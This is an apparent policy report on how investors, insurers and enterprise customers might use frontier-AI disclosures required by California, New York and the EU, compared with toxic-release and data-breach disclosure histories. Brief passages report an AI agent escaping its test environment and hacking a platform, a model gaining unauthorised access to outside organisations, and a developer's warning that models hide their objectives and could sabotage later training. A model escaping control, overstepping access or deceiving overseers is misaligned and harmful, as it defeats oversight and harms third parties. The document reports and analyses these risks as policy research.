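# Investors, insurers and enterprise customers as users of mandated AI disclosures

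## What the disclosure laws make public, and to whom

California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules requiring developers of the most capable AI models to disclose how they manage the risk of very large accidents. These frontier developers are companies that train models with more computing power than a threshold set in the law. The larger ones must write a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must also issue a transparency report with each new model (many companies call theirs a system card or model card) and send an incident report to a public authority after a serious safety event.

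Lawmakers wrote these rules for governments and citizens. In the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature names "the government and the public" as those who need "timely and accurate information", and does not mention investors or insurers. But anyone can read a document on a public website, including people who control money that developers want. An investor decides what to pay for a developer's shares, or what interest to demand on its debt. An insurer decides whether to cover a developer, or a company that uses the developer's models, and sets the premium and the exclusions (the kinds of loss the policy does not cover). A business customer decides whether to buy, and on what contract terms.

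If alarming disclosures turned investors, insurers or enterprise customers against an AI developer, its capital, insurance or sales would cost it more. If these costs rose enough, the developer might slow its scaling, the practice of training more capable models by spending more on computing power, data and research. Whether this happens depends first on who has legal access to which disclosures.

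### Three sets of rules and their dates

California's law, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes. It covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any used in later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

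New York's law follows the Californian text closely but starts a year later. According to a law firm's client note, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. As of early December 2026, it does not yet bind anyone. The two states' frameworks and transparency reports are nearly identical, and another firm's client note, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, calls them identical. However, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while the Californian wording is how it "approaches" them. A strict New York official could interpret the New York wording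 as requiring more.

The European rules are older than the American ones and cover models trained with less computation. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The heaviest duties apply to models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, falls into this category. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

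The details are in a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

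Congress could override the state laws. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI firms and let Washington block unsafe models. The state duties stand unless Congress passes such a law.

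### What each document contains and who can read it

Access differs a good deal from one document to the next.

| Document | Who receives it, and when | What an outsider can read |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, California and New York | Everyone; a materially changed version within 30 days | The published text, less redactions |
| Safety framework, EU Code | The EU's AI Office, unredacted, within five business days of the developer's sign-off | A summary, if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
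| Transparency report, California and New York | Everyone, no later than the model's deployment | The published text, less redactions |
| Model report, EU Code | The AI Office; the developer writes it before release | A summary, on the same condition |
| Assessment of risk from a developer's internal use of its models, California and New York | A state office, normally every three months | Nothing |
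| Incident report, California | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Nothing; an anonymised summary from 1 January 2027 |
| Incident report, New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Nothing; an anonymised summary from 1 January 2028 |
| Incident report, EU Code | The AI Office and sometimes national authorities, within 2 to 15 days | Nothing by right |
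| Model documentation, EU Code | Firms that build on the model; the AI Office on request | Nothing by right |

The framework is the most informative of the public documents. A large frontier developer must cover ten topics in it, including the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the resulting safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model), and how risk assessments affect decisions to release a model or use it heavily in-house. The developer must comply with its own framework. If it does not, California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation; New York's maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations. These penalties are small for companies of this size, and neither act lets private readers sue a developer for breaking its framework.

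Developers may also make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe the kind of information they removed and explain why.

The public is entitled to less information under the European rules than under the American laws. Signatories of the Code give the AI Office their full framework, but the version they publish can be a summary without sensitive commercial information, according to *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of that part of the Code. This is a loss for investors because the European framework, unlike the American ones, has to include the developer's own estimate of when it will have a model beyond the highest risk tier that any of its models has yet reached. Investors could learn a lot about a company's plans from that estimate, but only the AI Office is sure to see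 it.

Every frontier developer publishes a transparency report with basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The duty to report arises when a developer deploys a model, meaning that it makes the model available for others to use. By then it has already paid for the training, so whatever a reader does with the report can affect only the next model. A company that trains a model and keeps it for itself publishes no transparency report on it, and assessments of internal use go to a state office in confidence.

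The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the California Public Records Act, under which anyone may request state documents. State officials can share the reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The first summary, which will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, is due to the Legislature and the Governor from 1 January 2027. Investors, insurers and enterprise customers therefore cannot yet have used California's incident reporting in a decision, unless someone leaked a report or a developer shared its own. Because the summary will not name developers, readers will not be able to use it to compare them.

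New York's version, as codified in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), has the same exemption, and its summary starts a year later still. It differs in sending reports of serious AI incidents to the new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also licenses and supervises the state's insurance companies and banks. So an insurance regulator will hold these reports, but the act lets the office send them only to other government bodies, not to underwriters, who decide for an insurer whether to take a risk. The office may also consider new publication duties where these would help safety and transparency, and the New York State Legislature's examples include information after a critical incident. American incident data might therefore reach the market by this route without a new statute.

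The states also define an incident narrowly. The definition covers theft of model weights or loss of control, if either leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises; and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises. Without death, injury or enormous damage, events like these would seem to count in California only if the model had deceived its developer in the way the statute describes.

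The Code's list is wider. It includes serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to health, property or the environment, and the developer has to supply a chain of events, a root cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses. An underwriter would value such a file, but Article 78 of the AI Act keeps it confidential. In the two cases of that summer, the AI Office found the documents that the companies had volunteered insufficient and asked for more, and the public learned of this from a Commissioner's speech in Dublin. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the events at all. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) raises the same doubt about a report that OpenAI filed. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office began sending formal requests to model developers only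 on 24 August, so the practice is a few months old.

Only the EU provides for disclosure specifically to business customers. Under Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Transparency Chapter*, another part of the Code, signatories give model documentation to "downstream providers", the firms that build a model into their own AI systems. These firms can also request other information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limits or to meet their own legal duties, and the developer normally has 14 days to answer. A software company that builds a claims-handling tool on a model qualifies, but a law firm that buys chatbot subscriptions for its staff probably does not. Recipients must keep the information confidential, so the software company cannot simply pass it on to its insurer.

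### Safety law, securities law and contract

Developers also disclose risks outside the AI safety laws, and readers can easily credit those laws with information that came from elsewhere. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States files a prospectus (Form S-1) with the securities regulator, including risk factors that warn of what could hurt the company or its shares. What it must disclose depends on what matters to an investor. Buyers of the shares can sue over a material misstatement, so the company's lawyers have a strong reason to include every danger they can think of. A warning about catastrophic misuse in Anthropic's prospectus is therefore securities disclosure, even if the company's safety framework covers the same subject.

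Contractual disclosures are private. A large customer can refuse to sign until the developer has answered its questions, and an insurer can refuse cover until the developer has completed a questionnaire. The answers go only to the party that asked, and they can be far more specific than anything on a website. They can also provide a remedy that the safety laws lack, since a customer may hold the developer to its answer in court and an insurer may refuse a claim if the applicant misled it.

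If an underwriter asks a developer about its safety testing and raises the premium because of the answer, disclosure has affected the premium. But this supports the case for SB 53 only if the underwriter used a document that SB 53 made public, or would not have known what to ask without it. According to the Californian findings, many developers published frameworks before any law required them to. For those companies, the law adds only what they would otherwise have left out or let lapse.

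### Four steps from disclosure to delay

For a mandated disclosure to slow scaling through the market, four things have to happen, and each would leave a different kind of trace.

1. **A reader can see the disclosure.** The legal texts and the developers' websites settle this.
2. **The reader uses it in a decision.** Good evidence would be an investment memo, an underwriting file or a purchasing checklist that cites the document. For a listed company, a share price move on the day of publication would also count, if no other news explains it. Proof that somebody downloaded the document is much weaker.
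3. **The decision changes the developer's terms.** One would look for a lower share price, a higher interest rate, a dearer or narrower insurance policy, a lost sale, or a new indemnity (a promise to pay the other side's losses), and compare it with the terms of a similar developer that had disclosed nothing of the sort.
4. **The changed terms delay or shrink training.** This would show in a postponed training run or a cancelled order for computing power, with some record that cost or customers were the reason. A delay alone proves little, because chips arrive late and experiments fail.

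If each of the four steps had an even chance of happening once the previous one had happened (an invented figure, for illustration), all four would happen one time in sixteen. Disclosure might also help a developer train sooner, because a reassuring framework could make capital cheaper and sales easier.

A developer might promise in its framework to halt the training of any model that crosses a certain capability threshold until specified safeguards work, then rewrite the passage to say only that it will "consider" a halt in light of what competitors are doing. That change is surely a material modification, so California's SB 53 requires the developer to publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days. Investors, insurers and enterprise customers can all read the new framework, but they may have to find the change themselves, because SB 53 does not require a marked-up comparison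 with the old text. The EU Code, by contrast, calls for a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed.

An investor's reaction to the revision is hard to predict. The old promise protected the public, but it also threatened revenue, since it could have delayed a product for months. A shareholder who thinks a catastrophe unlikely might value the company more highly after the change. A lender has more reason to dislike the change, because lenders don't share in the extra profit but lose money if the company collapses. So an investor may well use the disclosure and still not demand terms that are worse for the developer. Even if some investors did, training runs would shrink only if other funding were equally expensive or the developer chose to raise less. The revision that raised the developer's cost of capital would also have removed a formal reason to stop training.

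For insurers, the steps from disclosure to influence over the developer stop sooner. The industry appears to know about these laws. IRMI, a publisher for insurance and risk management professionals, has explained RAISE to its readers, and the New York Insurance Association, the trade body of the state's insurers, links to the amending bills in its legislative list. But IRMI's article explains the act's definitions and duties without suggesting what an underwriter should do with them. An underwriter who did notice the weakened promise would see that the revision mostly changes the odds of a gigantic loss. Those odds matter to the price of a policy, but the size of the disaster hardly does, because a policy with a $50 million limit pays out the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $10 billion. A worried insurer could charge more or exclude the risk, but the developer could then go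 without the cover and carry on training, because neither SB 53 nor RAISE requires it to buy insurance.

A buyer of a customer service tool, for example, would ask whether the revision changes the product. Usually it does not, because the model on sale stays the same. European downstream providers' right to further information would not help much either, because it covers what they need for integration and for their own legal duties, which would hardly include a promise about future training. Some buyers may still care, either to protect their reputation or to avoid depending on a supplier that a regulator might shut down. They could insist on an exit clause or choose a competitor. This would delay training only if enough buyers did it to noticeably reduce the revenue the developer was counting on for its next model, and if the competitor who won their business was scaling more slowly.

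### Catastrophic risk and ordinary losses

Part of the trouble in these examples is that the documents are about catastrophic risk. Both states define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Both laws exclude a loss in the value of equity from property damage, so a collapse in the share price, the harm an investor fears most directly, cannot make an event catastrophic under either law.

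Business insurance and supply contracts mostly deal with smaller, more routine harms, such as a chatbot promising a refund that the company does not offer, a coding assistant introducing a bug that takes a shop offline over a weekend, or a model sending one client's data to another. A developer's framework may contain an exemplary plan against bioweapons, but it does not give the model's error rate on tasks like reading invoices. The transparency report is somewhat more useful because its statement of intended uses and restrictions could help an insurer or a court decide whether a customer used the model in a way its maker had warned against. The European documentation for downstream providers is more useful still, but the public has no right to see it.

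The mismatch is worse for some users than for others. A single catastrophe could destroy the developer, so the framework deals with a risk that its shareholders bear, even if they choose to discount it. Insurers of ordinary firms have the least to learn from the framework. The large exception is correlated losses, which strike many policyholders at once because of a shared cause. A model that carries out cyberattacks on its own could cause such losses, so an insurer with thousands of cyber policies has good reason to read what a developer has published about that model, even if no policyholder has ever bought anything from the developer.

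## Two earlier disclosure laws, on toxic releases and data breaches

California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so nobody can yet measure how markets respond to it over time. Two older kinds of American disclosure law have a much longer record. One required factories to report the toxic chemicals they released, and economists still disagree about whether stock market pressure led those factories to pollute less. The other required companies to tell people when their personal data had leaked, and a market developed for insurance against the cost of doing so.

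### Toxic releases as news to investors

In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and a similar plant in West Virginia had a serious release the next year. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, Congress then passed an act in 1986 that created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of chemical releases. The act (text on govinfo) covered manufacturing plants with ten or more full-time employees that made, processed or used more than a set quantity of a listed chemical. Each plant had to report by 1 July 1988 for the previous calendar year, and every July after that. The first list had over 300 substances, and for each one a plant reported how much it had released into air, water and land or sent elsewhere as waste. The act set no limit on these amounts, so a plant could comply by reporting its releases, however large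 they were.

The EPA released the first year's figures on 19 June 1989, about 18 months after the end of the year they described. Nobody had tracked toxic emissions nationally before, so investors had little information beyond lawsuits, fines and known clean-up liabilities. The register reported figures by plant, so someone else had to work out which publicly traded company owned each plant and add up the totals. Many investors probably saw the figures in the press. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that print journalists were more likely to write about a company's releases when its figures were higher.

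Hamilton also examined whether shareholders cared, and did so with an event study, a method for estimating how far a piece of news moved a share price. The researcher first uses some months of ordinary trading to estimate how a share normally moves with the market:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here β measures how strongly the share follows the market, and α is the share's expected return on a day when the market doesn't move. The abnormal return is the share's actual return on the day of the news minus the return expected given the market's movement that day. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2. If the market falls by 1%, the share should fall by 1.2%, so a fall of 1.5% means an abnormal return of −0.3%. The researcher averages the abnormal returns of all the companies affected and checks whether the average is further from zero than chance would explain.

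McWilliams and Siegel (1997) point out that event studies are easy to conduct because they need only the companies' names, the event dates and the share prices. But they assume that prices reflect expected future profits and that no other important news arrived at the same time.

*The Law and Economics of Environmental Information as Regulation* (Case, 2001) reports Hamilton's results. The 436 publicly traded companies in the sample had a negative and statistically significant average abnormal return on 19 June 1989. The average company lost $4.1 million in market value that day, or about $1.8 billion across the sample. Companies already facing liabilities for contaminated sites lost less, as did metal producers, which investors probably already saw as polluters. This pattern makes Hamilton's interpretation more plausible, since a disclosure should move a price only as far as it surprises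 investors.

Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, looked at what companies did after their share prices fell, using the 40 with the largest negative abnormal returns in 1989. Most of the 40 were in the dirtiest third of their industries per dollar of revenue, though not among the largest polluters in absolute terms. In later years, the 40 cut their reported emissions more than other companies in the same industries. They also had fewer and less severe oil and chemical spills, and were less likely to receive large government fines.

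These results fit the idea that shareholders punished the companies and the companies responded. They also fit another explanation, that companies that polluted heavily for their size had the most cheap improvements available and would have made many of them anyway. In a 2000 working paper that Case cites, Konar and Cohen themselves noted that companies without a significant fall in their share price had also cut emissions.

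Case also describes a study of chemical companies by Khanna, Quimio and Bojilova (1998), who followed the yearly releases from 1989 to 1994. The market's reaction was not significant in the first year but was in the next five, especially for companies whose record was getting worse over time and relative to others. Investors seem to have learned more from repeated figures than from a single one. The companies reduced what they released on site but sent more waste elsewhere, much of it to recycling and energy recovery plants, so the total they generated hardly changed. That may well have been better for the neighbours, but it shows that a company can improve the number outsiders watch without much changing the underlying activity.

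### Doubts about the stock market explanation

The most damaging criticism comes from Bui (2005), who argues in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* that the earlier studies overstated their statistical significance. Every company in Hamilton's sample had the same event date, but the studies' calculations treated each company's abnormal return as independent of the others. Stocks in related industries rise and fall together for many reasons, even after subtracting the movement of the market as a whole.

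A made-up example shows how much correlation between shares can matter. Suppose each of 436 shares has an abnormal return that typically varies by 2 percentage points from day to day. If the shares are independent, chance will typically move their average by only about 0.1 points, so an average fall of 0.3% looks like strong evidence that something happened. But if each pair of shares has a correlation of just 0.05, chance will typically move the average by nearly 0.5 points, and a fall of 0.3% is unremarkable.

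Bui tested this on oil refiners. The usual method gave companies that reported to the inventory an average abnormal return of about −0.7% on the first announcement day, with a standard error of 0.3 points, in line with the earlier studies. Bui then treated the reporting companies as a single portfolio, so that their shared movements counted as part of the ordinary variation. The portfolio's return differed significantly from normal at the 5% level on only four of 50 days around the yearly announcements, and on two of those four it was higher than normal. Chance alone would produce two or three such days. The 1990 announcement also fell on the day that OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, announced a price increase, which shows how easily other news can obscure the effect of a disclosure.

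Bui's sample was small, with about 50 reporting companies in any year, and covered only one industry, so it can't prove that investors in other industries ignored the figures. Konar and Cohen were also able to use the abnormal returns of 1989 to identify companies that later cut emissions more than their peers, which would be odd if those returns were only noise. Investors probably did learn something from the first release, but how much they learned, and whether their reaction mattered, is far less certain than the $4.1 million figure suggests.

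Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, according to EPA figures that Bui cites. For refineries, Bui credits government more than shareholders. About 35 states had added their own rules to the federal register by 2004, and some set numerical targets for cutting releases. Bui estimated that moving an average refinery from a state with no additional rules to a state with a target would cut its toxic releases, relative to its capacity, by 86%. States that only required more reporting or offered technical help had no significant effect. Ordinary air pollution rules also helped, because equipment that refineries installed to control other pollutants captured some toxic ones too. Disclosure may still have started the process by showing state officials where the problem was.

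Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied thousands of sites after the EPA lengthened the list of chemicals, and found that sites owned by private firms improved faster than others. Private firms have no public share price to protect, so something other than the stock market must have prompted the improvement. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) compares three highly polluting industries and reports that investors' reactions in later years varied between them, with no reaction in pulp and paper.

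In *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, Cohen (2001) looked back on this work and accepted that the inventory had changed companies' behaviour, but thought the mechanism unclear. Securities analysts had little use for the data, partly because the format did not suit them. Cohen also found little evidence that bad environmental news caused companies reputational losses beyond the fines and clean-up bills that investors expected. This caution deserves weight because it comes from one of the two researchers behind the best-known evidence for market pressure.

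Even read favourably, this history gives limited support to the idea that disclosure could slow AI scaling, because the factories cut a by-product of their production. Bui found that refineries' output rose from about 14.6 million barrels a day in 1987 to 16 million in 1995 while their toxic releases fell, and that the loss of productivity was small. The closest parallel in AI would be a developer that improved its safeguards and kept training larger models. An investor can ask for fewer accidents without asking the developer to produce less.

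### How breach notices created losses to insure

California also passed the first data breach notification law, which took effect in July 2003 and required businesses to tell Californians when an unauthorised person had acquired certain unencrypted personal data about them. In early 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint wrote to about 35,000 Californians whose records had gone to fraudsters, and people elsewhere wanted to know whether the company had lost their records too. ChoicePoint then notified well over 100,000 more people. Other states began to pass similar laws, and all fifty states had one by 2018.

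Each breach law required companies to notify individuals by letter, but together the letters produced a public record. Journalists reported the larger breaches, some state attorneys general posted the notices online, and a consumer group, the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, kept a list from 2005. Commercial data firms added costs from court cases and company accounts. *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (Romanosky, 2016) used one such database of about 12,000 incidents. It found that the typical incident cost the company less than $200,000, roughly what it spent on computer security in a year, though a few cost far more. An insurer could not have estimated that distribution from its own few early claims.

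The breach notification laws also made breaches expensive in predictable ways, which mattered at least as much to insurers. A company that lost customer records now had to find out whose they were, write to those people and staff a call centre, and it usually paid for credit monitoring and lawyers as well. Cyber policies covered these bills. Before the laws, a company could often keep quiet about a breach and leave its customers to bear the harm, so it had much less to insure.

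Some evidence suggests that the notices reduced harm. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared states before and after they adopted such laws and estimated that identity theft from breaches fell by 6.1% on average. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) found that shareholders reacted only briefly. The average abnormal return was about −0.6% around the announcement of a breach, and the effect stopped being statistically significant within days. Because companies announce breaches on different dates, this estimate largely avoids the problem that Bui found in the toxic release studies.

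### What insurers did with the information

American insurers must file many of their policies and pricing rules with state regulators, so researchers could check whether insurers use records of thousands of breaches to charge careless companies more than careful ones. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky, Ablon, Kuehn and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 200 of these filings, covering what the policies insured, the questions insurers asked applicants and the formulas for premiums.

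Insurers' pricing formulas were often crude. Some insurers charged a flat rate. Many started with a base premium that depended on the applicant's revenue or assets, then adjusted it for the industry, the policy limit and the deductible, which is the part of a loss the customer bears. Only some adjusted the price for the applicant's security. Several said in their filings that they lacked enough loss data of their own and had borrowed from competitors' rates or from other kinds of insurance. In their questionnaires, insurers asked much more about how much personal data an applicant held than about the technology protecting it. They were pricing this way more than a decade after the first notification laws. Breach notices recorded that a company had lost data and roughly how many people were affected, but seldom which defences the company had in place, so insurers learned more from them about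 the size of losses than about how to prevent them.

In *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, Woods and Moore (2020) found little reason to think that cyber insurance had improved companies' security before a breach. Discounts for good security were small or absent, and an insurer that asked harder questions than its rivals risked losing the sale to them. They saw more value in insurance after a breach, when insurers could supply experienced lawyers and forensic investigators to companies that had never faced one before.

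In *Data Breach, Privacy, and Cyber Insurance*, Talesh (2018) gives insurers a larger role. Drawing on interviews and observation at industry conferences, Talesh describes them as "compliance managers" who give policyholders risk assessments, training, model procedures and help with notification laws. The two accounts can be reconciled, because an insurer can shape how a company prepares for and handles a breach without making the breach much less likely. Talesh's evidence is strong on the services that insurers offered but weaker on whether policyholders who used them had fewer losses.

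### Ransomware and the demand for controls

Insurers abandoned their relaxed approach when ransomware changed the claims they received. In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt a company's files and demand payment to unlock them, often after stealing copies as a second threat. The victim loses income while its systems are down, so a company with few personal records, which insurers would earlier have priced as a modest risk, can have a very large claim. The pipeline operator Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million in May 2021 after an attack that interrupted fuel supplies on the American east coast. The US Treasury's financial crimes unit counted $590 million in suspicious transactions linked to ransomware in the first half of 2021, compared with $416 million in all of 2020.

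According to the rating agency Fitch, claims and related legal costs on standalone US cyber policies took 73% of premiums in 2020, up from an average of 42% in the previous five years. After paying brokers, staff and overheads as well, many insurers were losing money or close to it. They responded by raising prices, and the broker Marsh reported that American cyber premiums in the last quarter of 2021 were on average 130% higher than a year before. Insurers also cut their limits for ransomware and began to refuse applicants who lacked particular controls. They usually required multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity beyond a password), software that detects attacks on individual computers, and backups that an intruder could not reach.

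Some insurers enforced these conditions. In 2022 Travelers sued a policyholder, International Control Services, to cancel its cover after a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had claimed in its application to use multi-factor authentication throughout, but used it only to protect its firewall. The two sides soon agreed to void the policy. Other applicants could see that a careless answer might leave them uninsured.

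Insurers' tighter terms are the clearest case in either history of financial firms changing what other companies did, but statutory disclosure played only a minor part. Notification laws had created the market for cyber insurance, and their records helped insurers set early prices, but insurers tightened their terms because they were paying claims. Many notification laws did not clearly cover attacks that locked files without exposing personal data, so insurers' claims departments understood the shift to such attacks better than any reader of public notices.

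It is harder to say how much the new controls reduced losses. Claims fell as a share of premiums in 2022, but premiums had risen so much that the share would have fallen even if security had not improved. Russia's invasion of Ukraine also disrupted some of the criminal groups. By 2023 prices were falling and insurers were competing for customers again.

### Can insurers act as regulators?

*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) makes the general case for relying on insurers. An insurer that will have to pay for accidents has a motive to prevent them. It can charge risky customers more, refuse the worst, leave part of each loss with the policyholder, inspect premises, advise on prevention and check after an accident whether the customer kept its promises. It also sees claims from many companies, while each company sees only its own accidents. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that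 competition rewards insurers for judging risk accurately, and that in some fields they can set and enforce safety standards better than a government agency with poorer information.

Abraham and Schwarcz (2022) reply in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* that insurers' interest in safety is weaker than this suggests. An insurer makes money by collecting more in premiums than it pays out, which it can do in a dangerous industry as well as a safe one if it prices the risk correctly. An industry that becomes much safer will buy less insurance or pay less for it. If an insurer spends heavily to discover which precautions work, its rivals may also copy its requirements or win the customers it made safer at the next renewal. The policy limit also caps how much an insurer gains by preventing a disaster.

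The history of cyber insurance partly supports both sides. For years insurers behaved much as Abraham and Schwarcz would predict, growing the market and asking few hard questions. When losses mounted, they used nearly all the tools that Ben-Shahar and Logue list, but most of the precautions they required were ones that security specialists had recommended for years. Making familiar advice a condition of cover is useful, but it depends on someone already knowing what works. No precaution against an AI system deceiving its developer has a track record like that of offline backups.

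Insurers can also fail to learn from the claims they pay. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, found that lawyers often direct breach investigations to keep the findings out of later lawsuits. To protect that confidentiality, they may tell investigators not to write a full report, or may withhold the report from the insurer. An insurer may therefore pay millions for an attack without ever getting a proper account of how it happened. AI developers facing lawsuits after an accident would have the same reason to limit what they record and share.

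### How AI disclosures compare

Investors and insurers could work with these older disclosures, however imperfectly, because the disclosures had features that AI safety documents have only in part.

Readers of the toxic inventory could compare two plants, or the same plant in two different years, by the number of pounds released. The measure was crude, since a pound of a mild irritant counted as much as a pound of a carcinogen, but it still seems to have affected behaviour. Tomar found a similar effect with greenhouse gases, where facilities cut emissions after they could compare their own figures with their peers'. Safety frameworks have no such common measure. Each developer defines its own risk tiers and writes its own tests for them, so a model that crosses a threshold at one company might not cross it at another. Transparency reports do contain test scores, but the laws don't require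 all developers to run the same tests under the same conditions. An analyst can still follow changes in one developer's wording over time, but that takes expertise and doesn't produce a number for a pricing formula.

Romanosky had thousands of incidents to work with. Severe AI incidents, as the state laws define them, should be very rare, which makes statistics on them nearly useless to an underwriter. Suppose ten large developers operate for five years without a catastrophe. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record would be compatible with a yearly chance of catastrophe of almost 6% for each developer, and also with a chance of one in a million. No insurer could set a sensible premium from that range, and an investor could defend almost any view of the risk. Reports of near misses would accumulate much faster, but the fullest ones will go to the EU's AI Office in confidence.

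The toxic release inventory named each plant, and a breach notice names the company that lost the data. AI developers likewise publish frameworks and transparency reports under their own names, but the American summaries of incident reports will be anonymised. A summary could still help an insurer estimate how often incidents happen across the industry, much as the early breach lists did. There are so few frontier developers that readers may sometimes guess which one a summary describes, but an underwriter would struggle to defend a premium based on a guess.

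Breach notification laws created costs that insurers could cover, and toxic release data gave some indication of future fines and clean-up costs. AI safety frameworks and incident reports create no comparable costs. The penalties for breaking a framework are small, and an incident report costs little more than the staff time to write it. The harm from an AI incident might be immense, but if it exceeds the developer's assets and insurance coverage combined, the victims or the government will bear the rest, and nobody will have charged the developer for that risk in advance.

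Cyberattacks that AI systems carry out come closest to having all four features. Companies already suffer attacks often, cyber policies pay for many of them, and insurers know which of their customers were attacked. If AI raised the number or cost of these attacks, insurers would see the change in their claims, probably before any state summary reached them. They would most likely respond as they did to ransomware, by demanding better defences from the companies they insure. The developer whose model made the attacks possible is usually not their customer, so insurers could put pressure on it only if they could trace the losses to its model and recover the money.

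## Investors and the stock market listings of Anthropic and SpaceX

Two developers of frontier AI models sold shares to the public for the first time in 2026. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that owns the AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion in June. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion in November, the largest listing on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

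A stock market listing is about the best available test of whether investors use safety disclosures. The company has to describe its risks in writing, large investors have weeks to study them, and their orders produce a price on a known date. California's SB 53 had been in force for more than ten months when Anthropic's shares went on sale, so any investor could read the company's safety framework.

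### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the risk factors took up nearly a third of its 335 pages. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS that companies going public commonly list many risks. The length of the list is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic is unusually dangerous or unusually candid.

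Anthropic wrote in its filing that people inside and outside the company worried that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports. The company told investors that its most capable models had shown abilities that could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. It also admitted that its safeguards were incomplete and that people had already got round some of them.

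*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic's warning about its own use of AI. Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model, meaning one that doesn't behave as its developer intended, could introduce flaws into the training of later models. Anthropic added that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, so it might become less able to measure their alignment. It also warned that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe, and that its dispute with the Pentagon might lead customers to demand stronger contracts.

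In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic played down existential risk by mentioning it only briefly and in the passive voice, and by mostly treating alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. The wording supports the complaint. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company and gave no estimate of the risk, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A securities lawyer would probably prefer the prospectus's approach, because it discloses the danger without committing the company to a number.

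Anthropic would very likely have given these warnings without SB 53, because securities law already required it to disclose material risks and it had talked about this kind of risk for years. Because of SB 53, Anthropic publishes its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it says covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control, and uses tiers to judge how capable a model is in each area. An investor could use the framework to check whether the company has a method for dealing with the dangers in the prospectus, but would have to work out what a given tier means for profits.

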